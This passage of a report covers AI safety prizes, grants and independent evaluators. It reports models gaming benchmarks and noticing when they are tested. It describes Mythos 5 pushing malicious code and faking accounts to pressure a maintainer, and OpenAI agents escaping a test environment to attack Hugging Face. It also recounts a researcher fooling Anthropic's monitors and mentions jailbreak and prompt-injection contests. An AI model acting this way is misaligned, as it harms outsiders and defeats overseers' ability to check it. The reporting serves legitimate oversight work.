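Capital and a guaranteed buyer do little good if the funder has asked for the wrong thing. The US Air Force gives research contracts to small businesses through the national Small Business Innovation Research programme. For decades, its officials described in detail each technology they wanted and invited companies to compete to develop it. In 2018 the Air Force added open topics, which let companies propose anything that might be useful to it.

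Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong compared the two approaches in *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021). An open award typically began with about $50,000 for three months, during which the company had to look for someone in the Air Force who wanted its product. Companies that succeeded could apply for a larger contract, often worth around $750,000, to develop the product. First awards on the conventional topics were usually about $150,000.

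Officials scored each application, so Howell and colleagues could compare companies that narrowly won an award with companies that narrowly missed one. Winning an open award raised a company's chance of attracting venture capital over the next two years by about five percentage points. It also made the company more likely to patent and to win defence contracts outside the small-business programme. Winning a conventional award had no clear effect on any of these, but it made a company more likely to win another award from the same programme.

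Comparing companies that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost provides strong evidence that open awards helped the winners. It is weaker evidence that the conventional topics would have worked better if officials had described them more broadly, because the open topics attracted different applicants, which tended to be younger companies, many of which had never worked for the military. The study also followed the companies for only a few years, which is a short time in military procurement.

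Open topics make sense when companies know about useful technologies that the funder has not thought of. NASA already knew that its cargo programme had to deliver food and equipment to the space station. Its suppliers lacked the capital to build a spacecraft, and $50,000 and a free choice of topic would not have helped them much. The large vaccine companies had both capital and a nearly finished product, so they most needed a buyer.

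## Prizes for AI safety research and what they produced

People suggested prizes for AI safety before anyone had worked out what to reward. *Progress and Prizes in AI Alignment*, an early forum post, asked why the field had no equivalent of the XPRIZE. It answered that an honest competition needs very clear guidelines, which nobody could yet write for alignment.

Organisers of AI safety prizes mostly asked experts to pick the best entries. Six contests between 2017 and 2025 attracted roughly 750 entries and paid out a little under $1 million.

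| Contest | What entrants had to produce | Entries | Money offered | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Alignment Prize**, 2017–18 | Any new public work on alignment | 99 over four rounds | $5,000 in the first round, more later | $60,000 in 17 awards |
| **Eliciting latent knowledge**, 2022 | A way to train an AI system to report what it knows | 197 | $5,000 to $50,000 per proposal | $274,000 in 56 awards |
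| **Inverse Scaling Prize**, 2022–23 | A task that larger language models do worse | 99 over two rounds | Up to $250,000 | $55,000 in 11 awards |
| **AI Alignment Awards**, 2023 | Ideas on either of two alignment problems | 118 | Up to $100,000 per entry | 12 awards of $1,000 to $16,000 |
| **AI Worldviews Contest**, 2023 | An essay on when advanced AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be | 135 | $225,000 | $225,000 in 6 awards |
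| **SafeBench**, 2024–25 | A benchmark for AI safety | Nearly 100 | $250,000 | $250,000 in 8 awards |

### Why the AI Alignment Prize ended

In November 2017, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) offered $5,000 for publicly posted work that advanced the understanding of alignment. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano provided the money. Entries had to first appear online within a window of about two months, and later rounds lasted two to six months.

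The organisers of the AI Alignment Prize liked the first entries so much that they paid out three times what they had promised. But the number of entries then fell, according to LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*.

| Round | Entries | Money paid | Money paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 | 37 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | 12 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | 10 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

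Fewer people entered the last round than the first, and the average entry earned five times as much. That should have drawn some people back if they had entered only for the money. Entrants seem to have judged their chances by who was winning. Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave the second round's first prize to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, two established academics. One of the two first prizes in the fourth round went to Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who already worked on alignment full time. Several readers commented that they no longer considered entering because most of the winners would have done the work anyway.

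In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize after the fourth round because participation kept falling. In the discussion, an organiser said the early rounds had benefited from novelty and the prize offered too little prestige. He thought ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons, but readers were later still asking where the post was.

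One reader argued that the organisers had given up too early. People plan research many months ahead, so a prize changes what they work on only if they expect it to still exist when they finish. This is a good point, because the rounds were so short that someone who needed a year for a project could win only by having started it before the round opened.

The prize made a difference to some people. Vanessa Kosoy, who won the third round with a long research agenda, said she would probably not have written it without the prize, or would have written it much later. Alexander Turner, who won money in the last two rounds, developed his first winning idea in his spare time while he was a student researching the design of molecules. He has since made a career in alignment, but he was already trying to enter the field, as he had developed the idea for an application to an AI safety research centre.

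ALTER, an Israeli research nonprofit, offered a $50,000 prize for the best contribution to Kosoy's agenda by October 2023, and said it might also offer the winner a research job.

### The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a camera in the room will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The system may have enough information to work out that the diamond is gone. But if people train it by rewarding answers that look right to them, it may learn to report that the diamond is safe, as a person watching the camera would. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the system to report what it knows.

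The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded in 2021, had studied ELK by proposing training methods and then looking for a case in which each would fail. In early 2022 it ran a contest that used such counterexamples to judge entries. *Prizes for ELK proposals* set out the rules. A proposal earned $5,000 if it survived every counterexample on a published list, even if the judges could think of a new one that defeated it. It could earn up to $50,000 if it was new to the judges and either looked promising enough or required a new idea to defeat.

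The list was a clever way to set a target for a problem nobody could solve. Entrants could check their work against it before submitting. The judges still had plenty of discretion, and the rules included a warning that they were not fully precise.

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, but did not award the top prize of $50,000.

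Many proposals overlapped. For example, several entrants noticed that an honest system's answers would depend on whether the diamond was there, while a system imitating a human observer would give the same answer whenever the picture was the same. They suggested rewarding more varied answers. But a dishonest system could earn that reward by choosing at random among stories a human would find plausible. That objection was already on the list, so the best proposals of this kind received only honourable mentions.

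The Center found some new tricks and counterexamples, but said most entries explored approaches it had already considered. It had underestimated how much the entries would overlap. It also admitted that its standards had shifted between the two halves of the contest, and that it had no time to correct mistakes.

The Center said from the start that it mainly wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and that it was willing to pay for ideas it already knew. The contest looks better by that standard than as a way to buy new ideas, for which $274,000 was a high price. Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who would have won $15,000 if he had not been on the Center's board, estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on his proposals. He came to understand the problem, though he did not think his proposals were real progress.

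The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists eight people who shared $70,000 for early proposals. One of them, Jacob Hilton, later joined the Center's research staff, but he was already working at OpenAI when he entered, so the contest did not bring him into AI. Another, Sam Marks, went on to work on alignment at Anthropic. The Center itself next wrote a paper on a mathematical problem that it considered central to its approach to ELK.

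In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes again, this time for a task that a computer can score. Contestants receive the weights of a small, randomly generated neural network and must estimate its average output over random inputs with limited computation. The obvious method is to run the network many times and take the average. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that the Center's researchers hope for methods that work out the answer from the weights instead, because a very capable AI system might behave well whenever it suspected a test. They describe their earlier prizes as either more educational or less central to their research.

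The first full phase made the network four times deeper, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) put the total prize money at more than $150,000. The organisers know that entrants could cheat the program that counts computation, so they do not rely entirely on the score. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $10,000 in one phase and $20,000 in the next for the method that teaches the organisers most. Entrants may use AI as much as they like, and the Center wants to find out whether it can learn anything from code that AI mostly wrote.

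### Two contests for arguments and ideas

AI Alignment Awards asked for ideas on how to prevent or detect cases in which an AI system learns the wrong goal but pursues it competently, and on how to build a system that lets people shut it down. The contest was open to people with no experience in AI safety. The organizers advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but warned that most would be far smaller.

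The largest of the seven main prizes was $16,000, and five other entrants received $1,000 each, according to AI Alignment Awards. These figures imply a total of between about $57,000 and $101,000.

Someone helping to run the Inverse Scaling Prize worried that the contest would look suspicious to established machine learning researchers, even if the judging was fair and the entries were good. Large sums, a small panel and vague criteria could make the whole field seem careless with money. A count of entries would not reveal this harm, since the people put off would stay away.

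The first sponsor of the AI Worldviews Contest was the Future Fund, a charity financed by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2022 the fund published its own probabilities for several questions about AI, including a 15 percent chance of catastrophe from losing control of human-level AI if such AI arrived by 2070. It offered $500,000 for any analysis that moved this figure down to 7 percent or up to 35 percent. Entrants could not check whether an analysis had met either threshold, because that depended on whether the fund had changed its own mind.

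FTX collapsed that November, which ended the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, launched its own version in March 2023 and asked for considerations that might change its views. It accepted essays published as far back as September 2022, according to EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, so work finished before the launch could win money.

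Open Philanthropy paid $225,000 to the six winners of its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest. Their essays mostly argued that AI was less dangerous or further away than many people in the field believed. One used interest rates to argue that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft acknowledged that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. The judges had sometimes rewarded clear arguments for conclusions they rejected.

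Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute a $75,000 award, outside the contests, for a tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters debated the risk of human extinction. It considered this work the best recent challenge to its views. It had not funded the tournament, but soon afterwards it recommended $6.3 million in grants for the Institute's research over three years, more than six times what all six contests in the table paid out.

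### What happened to the Inverse Scaling Prize's findings

Language models usually get better as developers make them larger and train them on more data. The Inverse Scaling Prize was for tasks on which they get worse, since such a task might show that training encourages bad behaviour. In one winning task, the user redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. Smaller models were more likely to answer 4, while larger ones tended to answer 3, apparently because they had learned the usual value too well.

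Entrants submitted at least 300 examples of a task and showed how a public series of models performed on it. The organisers then tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by finding a quirk of one company's models. They also hired people to check the answers for the winning tasks, because a task with wrong answers marked as right would also have shown inverse scaling. The organisers could judge entries more carefully than in the theory contests because a dataset can be tested.

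The organisers offered one grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. They received 99 submissions and awarded eleven third prizes, one more than planned, but none of the larger ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) explains that many tasks showed inverse scaling, but none demonstrated convincingly enough that the failure would matter in the real world. The Future Fund, which had promised the prize money, collapsed about two weeks after the contest closed, so Open Philanthropy paid instead.

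Withholding the larger prizes turned out to be wise. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the eleven winning tasks on a Google model trained with about five times as much computing power as any in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling, with performance falling steadily as models grew. On six, performance fell and then rose again, and on one it improved. Adding one solved example to the question ended the steady decline on those four.

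Wei and colleagues suggest that many of the tasks contain an easier task that resembles the real one. Small models can do neither, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the easier task and get the wrong answer, while the largest can tell the two apart. In another winning task, models had to judge whether someone had been right to take a bad bet that happened to pay off. Accuracy fell across several OpenAI models, then jumped to 100 percent with GPT-4.

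McKenzie and colleagues accept that many of the trends reversed, but point out that on three of the six tasks the largest Google model still did worse than the smallest. GPT-4 also did badly on a task that asked models to end a famous phrase with an unexpected word. On one task the trend went the other way. Models first improved at copying out a sentence that contained an instruction, then got worse as they became more likely to obey it, a weakness that companies still struggle with.

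Although many of the contest's original findings did not last, it gave researchers a useful set of public tasks on which performance trends can change direction as models grow, and a warning against predicting a large model's behaviour from smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) returned to the idea with new tasks on which models do worse when they spend longer reasoning. The contest awarded $55,000 in prizes and required a good deal of work by the organisers and the companies that ran the tests.

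### Prizes for benchmarks and for predicting their results

The SafeBench competition awarded prizes for benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests that researchers can run on any AI system. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran it with money from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easy it was to score. Three winners received $50,000 each, and five others shared the remaining $100,000.

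At least two of the top three benchmarks already had other support. The company Invariant Labs and the Swiss university ETH Zurich developed AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can take control of AI agents. They had released it and presented it at a major conference the year before it won, according to Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition*. Students at two Stanford research centres built Cybench, which measures hacking skills, under the supervision of three professors, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*.

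The US government's AI Safety Institute had used both benchmarks in its own tests before they won. That suggests the judges chose well, but the award cannot explain that early use. SafeBench stayed open for eleven months, and the announcement may have encouraged other teams to start something new. For these two benchmarks, the competition worked much like a recognition prize, and the universities and the company paid for the research.

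Stanford's AI Measurement Science group ran a contest in the autumn of 2026 to predict benchmark results. Entrants wrote programs that read a description of an AI system and a question, then estimated the probability that the system had answered correctly. If the predictions were accurate, evaluators might not have to run every test on every new model.

The score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A prediction of 90 percent scores 0.01 when the system was right and 0.81 when it was wrong. Always predicting 50 percent scores 0.25, so a useful program has to score below that. As in CASP, the protein contest, the organisers test entries on unpublished results.

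Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* lists no cash prize. The top teams present their methods at a workshop, and every team that submits an entry shares authorship of a paper about the results. The ten best teams must publish their code to appear in the ranking. Submissions closed on 30 November, and the organisers are still reviewing the leading entries.

### Paying people to find flaws

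A company can test its safeguards by paying outsiders to try to defeat them. A prize for this is much easier to judge than one for solving an open question about alignment, because the company can repeat an attack and see whether it works.

In April 2026, OpenAI offered a reward to researchers who could reliably get past the protections that stop GPT-5.5 from giving out dangerous biological information. In July it made the programme permanent, moved testing to GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward to $50,000, NDTV reported. It may also pay smaller sums for partial findings. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

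Secrecy is sensible here, because a published flaw could help someone build a weapon. But it also means outsiders can't tell whether a reward went unclaimed because the safeguards were very good or because too few skilled people tried.

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has run public contests since September 2024 in which people compete to make AI models break their rules. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company launched its largest contest in October 2026, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the startup Reflection AI. The contest tests whether AI agents obey hostile instructions hidden in material they come across while working.

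These contests brought in people from outside the field. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. About 15,000 people joined Gray Swan's online community, though many may never have competed seriously. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to test the most advanced models, because setting up agent tests takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot.

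Few people could live on the winnings. In a contest that Gray Swan ran with Britain's AI Security Institute, the ten highest-ranked testers earned about $54,000 in total, and none received more than $9,262, according to Gray Swan. The company now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and invites the best performers to do paid testing on contract. Fredrikson has an interest in describing this route favourably, and Kahn does not report how many people have taken it.

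The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have set a puzzle about a language model with a hidden trigger. The people who set such a puzzle plant the trigger themselves, so they know the answer and can check entries easily. Such puzzles also give entrants a safe way to practise looking for hidden behaviour. But a method that finds a planted trigger may not find a flaw that appeared by accident during training, when nobody knows the answer.

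### Who entered, and who stayed?

Nobody seems to have measured how many people these contests brought into AI safety, or how many winners were still working on it years later. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that looked briefly at alignment prizes in 2022, noted the lack of information about earlier prizes' success and suggested surveying experts. Organisers have since published entry counts and lists of winners, but these don't show what the entrants would have done without the contests.

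Researchers could check without much difficulty how many winners and losers later published on AI safety, much as Sigurdson did for the scientists in DARPA's driverless vehicle race. The organisers have the names of several hundred people who entered and lost. The ELK contest would be a good place to start, because the people who received honourable mentions probably resembled the winners of the smallest prizes. With only 56 awards, though, a comparison would reveal only a large effect.

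For now, the best evidence comes from individual cases, and it differs by type of contest. The theory contests were open to anyone, but the AI Alignment Prize increasingly rewarded people who already worked in the field. The ELK contest spread its money more widely, giving awards to more than a quarter of the proposals, compared with 4 percent in the Worldviews Contest. Many small prizes give newcomers more reason to enter, as the farm machinery competitions of the nineteenth century also suggest.

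Benchmark contests suit people with academic jobs, because they can publish the same work as a paper. Rethink Priorities reports that participation in the Center for AI Safety's earlier contests depended heavily on whether the topic was part of mainstream research. A mainstream topic attracts more entrants, but it also makes it more likely that they would have done similar work without the prize.

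Contests to find flaws are the easiest to repeat, because every new model needs testing and the companies that sell them have a commercial reason to pay. Gray Swan has run such contests for two years, and OpenAI's programme no longer has an end date. By contrast, the organisers of AI Alignment Awards, the Worldviews Contest and SafeBench do not seem to have run them again or explained why not. A theorist who wanted to keep working on one of those problems had to look for a grant or a job.

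## Standing funding for AI safety and evaluation

A researcher who wants to spend years on an alignment problem needs a salary and often a lot of computing time. The money comes mainly from a few philanthropic foundations, a few governments and the AI companies. Much of it is in fixed-term grants, which the funder may not renew.

### Who pays, and for how long

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder in the field. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its technical AI safety team handled more than $140 million of grants in 2025. One open call that year had a budget of about $40 million and covered 21 research areas. Applicants started with a statement of only 300 words.

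Some organisations have relied on Coefficient Giving for years. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users, received about $25 million from it in three grants between 2021 and 2023. Grants like these can keep a team together, but the team has to persuade the same funder again each time one runs out.

The British government employs researchers directly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which describes itself as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security. According to a government factsheet, its staff test leading AI systems before and after release. They can move on to the next model without applying for a new grant.

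AISI also gives grants to outsiders. Its Challenge Fund offers universities and nonprofits £50,000 to £200,000 per project. According to AISI's *Grants*, applicants should hear back within about ten weeks and must propose research that would not happen without the money. Few prize organisers have tried to apply that condition, and a funder can do little to check it beyond asking the applicant. An earlier AISI programme selected 20 projects on risks to society, such as AI failures in hospitals, financial markets and power grids.

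Another British government funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. Like a DARPA programme, it began with one director's technical idea. An AI system would have to supply a mathematical proof that its plan was safe, and a simpler program would check the proof before anyone acted on the plan. Checking would take little effort, as it does for a proof in Lean. But somebody would still have to describe the relevant part of the world in mathematics and define what counts as safe, which is a large research problem.

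AI companies employ their own safety researchers, who have the best access to the models but work for the firms that sell them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Their combined commitment is more than ten times what Coefficient Giving's technical team handled in 2025. However, money for safeguards on commercial products may not pay for research that anyone else can use.

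### The Alignment Project

AISI's largest grant programme combines government, company and charitable money. According to AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025), the fund opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. Its first backers included Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business and two Canadian research bodies. Any university, company, nonprofit or independent team in the world could apply.

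The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get computing time and regular advice from an AISI researcher, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, and its timetable gave each of those applicants four weeks to improve the proposal with help from an AISI researcher. A separate panel then assessed the revised proposals. AISI announced the first 60 grants on 19 February 2026.

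Fewer than 8 percent of applicants won a grant, but about 700 of them dropped out after writing only an expression of interest. That should have reduced their wasted effort, although the US National Science Foundation's experience with short preliminary proposals shows that these can save less effort than funders expect.

The winners included people who had built their careers in other fields. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a project by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and information affect people's choices. They plan to examine, among other things, whether making an AI system remember or forget past interactions could change its behavior. A prize target for their project would be hard to write because nobody yet knows what a good answer would look like. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are working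 on a training method whose results would be easier to predict.

By the time of the announcement, OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government institute and several private funders had joined, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth. If all the money went to the 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000, enough to pay three researchers £75,000 a year for two years. The true average may be lower, because AISI described the £27 million in February as the total available and only later as the amount awarded.

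According to AISI's *How to apply*, the terms are stricter than those of a traditional grant. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team has submitted a report on its milestones, so a small group needs enough cash to start work. AISI then checks a final report against the agreed outcomes. The terms do not cover renewal. Each funder in the coalition may score applications by its own criteria, which could give AI companies some influence over which alignment research gets done.

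AISI has not run the second round. In February, it said it would open applications for it in the summer of 2026. It now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It has not given a reason on the project's website.

This matters most to people who had planned around the fund. Forty-one shortlisted teams spent up to four weeks improving proposals that AISI then rejected, and the teams cannot revise them for a second round. The 60 winners have no reason to count on a second grant from the same source. The earlier model of repeated grants suggests that this uncertainty also reduces a funder's influence over its researchers, since they have less future money to lose. AISI supervises these projects closely, which should help make up for that.

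### Why nobody finishes evaluating AI

A research project can end with a proof or a published method, but evaluation has to continue because each result describes one model and companies replace their models every few months. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, reviewed Anthropic's argument that two versions of its Opus 4 model posed little risk of sabotage (METR 2025). Less than five months later, METR was reviewing the company's argument about Opus 4.6 (METR 2026). In July AISI was testing Mythos 5, and by the end of the year it had tested Mythos 5.2.

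Tests also become too easy as models improve. AISI built two simulated computer networks to measure hacking ability. One requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that by May 2026 a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed that attack in six of ten attempts, up from three for an earlier version. It also completed the second simulation, which no model had done before. AISI started building harder tests with active defences.

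In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a test with tasks eight times longer than today's models can manage would remain useful for about 14 months, compared with two years at the eight-month doubling time AISI had estimated the previous November. The newest models have since improved faster than either estimate. A prize such as SafeBench can pay for a new benchmark, but not for replacing it once models outgrow it.

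When evaluators run out of good tests, they have to rely on weaker evidence. In early 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed little risk from automated research because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had already scored near the maximum on most of the relevant tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

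Developers collect training text from the web, so a model may also have seen a published test's questions and answers before an evaluator asks them. Keeping the test secret delays this but makes it harder for other researchers to check the test. Training can distort results even if the model has never seen the test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game those benchmarks.

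Models may also recognise that they are being tested. AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this as part of a wider problem, the weakening of several properties that let people oversee AI systems.

A model that considers this possibility does not necessarily believe it or change its behaviour. But if it behaves well, an evaluator cannot easily tell whether it would do the same outside the test. The evaluator can make the test more realistic, or look for evidence inside the model instead of relying on its behaviour. Both take research, and a later model may recognise a test that its predecessor did not.

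Even a test that a model does not recognise as a test has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model will behave in other settings. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. Funders therefore have to pay for better methods as well as more tests.

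### What an evaluator has to keep paying for

Evaluation needs people who already understand the latest models when a new one arrives. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* says METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months. This is roughly twice the Alignment Project's entire budget. Yet Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was still struggling to hire enough researchers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says donations helped it recruit from leading doctoral programmes and make some contractors permanent.

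Running the tests takes computing power, and running them safely takes additional work. During AISI's hacking tests in July 2026, models acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. AISI (2026) says that in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Nobody suffered real harm, but AISI then did extensive work to make its test environments more secure.

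Evaluators also attract human attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that someone had stolen a key to its account for running public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. Two months later, attackers searched its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it increased its spending on security. A prize entrant working from home would have trouble maintaining that level of security, and a company would be foolish to give confidential information to anyone without it.

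A company's internal information can change an evaluator's conclusions. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument for METR using the company's fuller internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and they put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training.

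The three reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the published report could not have reached that conclusion. The review was still fairly light, since the reviewers saw only the document and had no access to Anthropic's systems.

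In November 2026, METR published another review, with much wider access to private data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Access of this kind also takes time. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research planned to investigate at OpenAI for two days but needed six, over three visits, because they found gaps in the records and received a more complete set only on the last visit. In another project, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the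 attempt almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes. METR now wants to assess whole companies at regular intervals rather than examine each model when it goes on sale.

### Depending on the company under test

AI companies could easily pay for all this, but an evaluator that depends on their fees may hesitate to criticise them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. They add that research on financial auditing finds that such incentives systematically favour the client's management. An evaluator's staff may also own shares in the AI company they evaluate or hope to work there.

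METR refuses funding from the companies it evaluates and from their employees. Its donors include large American foundations, and Tom's Hardware reports that AISI also funds it. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta give METR free use of their models for testing. Several of its staff previously worked at these companies, and some of its donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that has long supported AI safety. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

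Free access also makes evaluators dependent on companies, which can withdraw it. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack, but they acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators in after future incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets.

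Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before could decide their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, only to redact confidential information.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and much the same access as its own risk assessment staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help competitors or criminals, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. The company is developing three levels of access, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in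 AI safety push* describes as follows.

| Level | What evaluators can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, on biological and chemical weapons) | What a narrow investigation needs | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, though Anthropic can require redactions and the evaluator can publicly dispute them |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what a risk assessment employee sees | Much the same as the second level |

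These terms are a clear improvement for METR. When Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their review, Anthropic could have blocked it, although it redacted nothing. METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of how the models are built. The last exclusion could matter because METR relied partly on information from companies about their models' design when it concluded, earlier in 2026, that watching the models' written reasoning was likely to work.

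Anthropic can still choose its evaluators and set the terms for the next one. Its executives compare the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank cannot replace one it dislikes. The main US supervisor of national banks gets most of its income from fees that the banks must pay by law. An evaluator can therefore be funded by companies and stay independent, provided the companies can't decide who gets the money or stop paying.

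The voluntary White House agreement that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 did not specify how reviews should work. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that it also left open who should fund them. The article describes a dispute at OpenAI over contact with outside evaluators. The company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with the evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account.

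### Too few people to give the money away

Sophie Kim and Ady Mehta estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world work seriously on AI safety grant-making. Coefficient Giving's technical team had three grant investigators in 2025, which averages out to about $47 million in grants each. That ratio is high but not unheard of, since DARPA's programme managers each oversaw about $30 million a year in 2018. DARPA's managers, though, have technical and contracting staff to help them run their programmes.

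The staff shortage affects which grants a funder can make. If the average grant were $1 million, each of the three investigators would have to approve about one a week to distribute $140 million in a year. If it were $100,000, each would have to approve about nine a week and read many more proposals. Renewing a large grant to an organisation the funder already knows is much quicker. Critics complain that AI safety money moves through personal networks around San Francisco and London, and a shortage of staff could produce that result even if every grant-maker wanted to find new people.

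The Alignment Project's call reached well beyond those networks, but careful selection took time. AISI had planned to decide by 19 November 2025, ten weeks after applications closed, but announced the winners three months after that date, though some applicants may have heard earlier. Critics say that other funders in the field can also take more than four months. In that time, the release of a new model may make a proposed experiment out of date.

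Reliance on a few donors is a further weakness. When the Future Fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy paid the Inverse Scaling Prize's winners in its place. A similar loss at Coefficient Giving would be much harder to cover, because no other foundation in the field gives on the same scale.

Hiring more grant-makers would help with both speed and reach, but they are hard to find. People who can judge a proposal on alignment or evaluation usually know enough to do the research themselves, so foundations have to recruit from the same small group as METR, AISI and the AI companies.

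## Proposals to pay for AI safety by results

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. AI safety nonprofits together spend roughly $1 billion a year, and the few dozen people who choose their grants already struggle to keep up.

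In April, Manifund, a charitable funding platform, launched an essay competition on how to manage "the coming torrent of funding". Some writers, in the competition and elsewhere, argued that funders should choose fewer researchers in advance and pay more for results.

### How much money there is, and when donors can spend it

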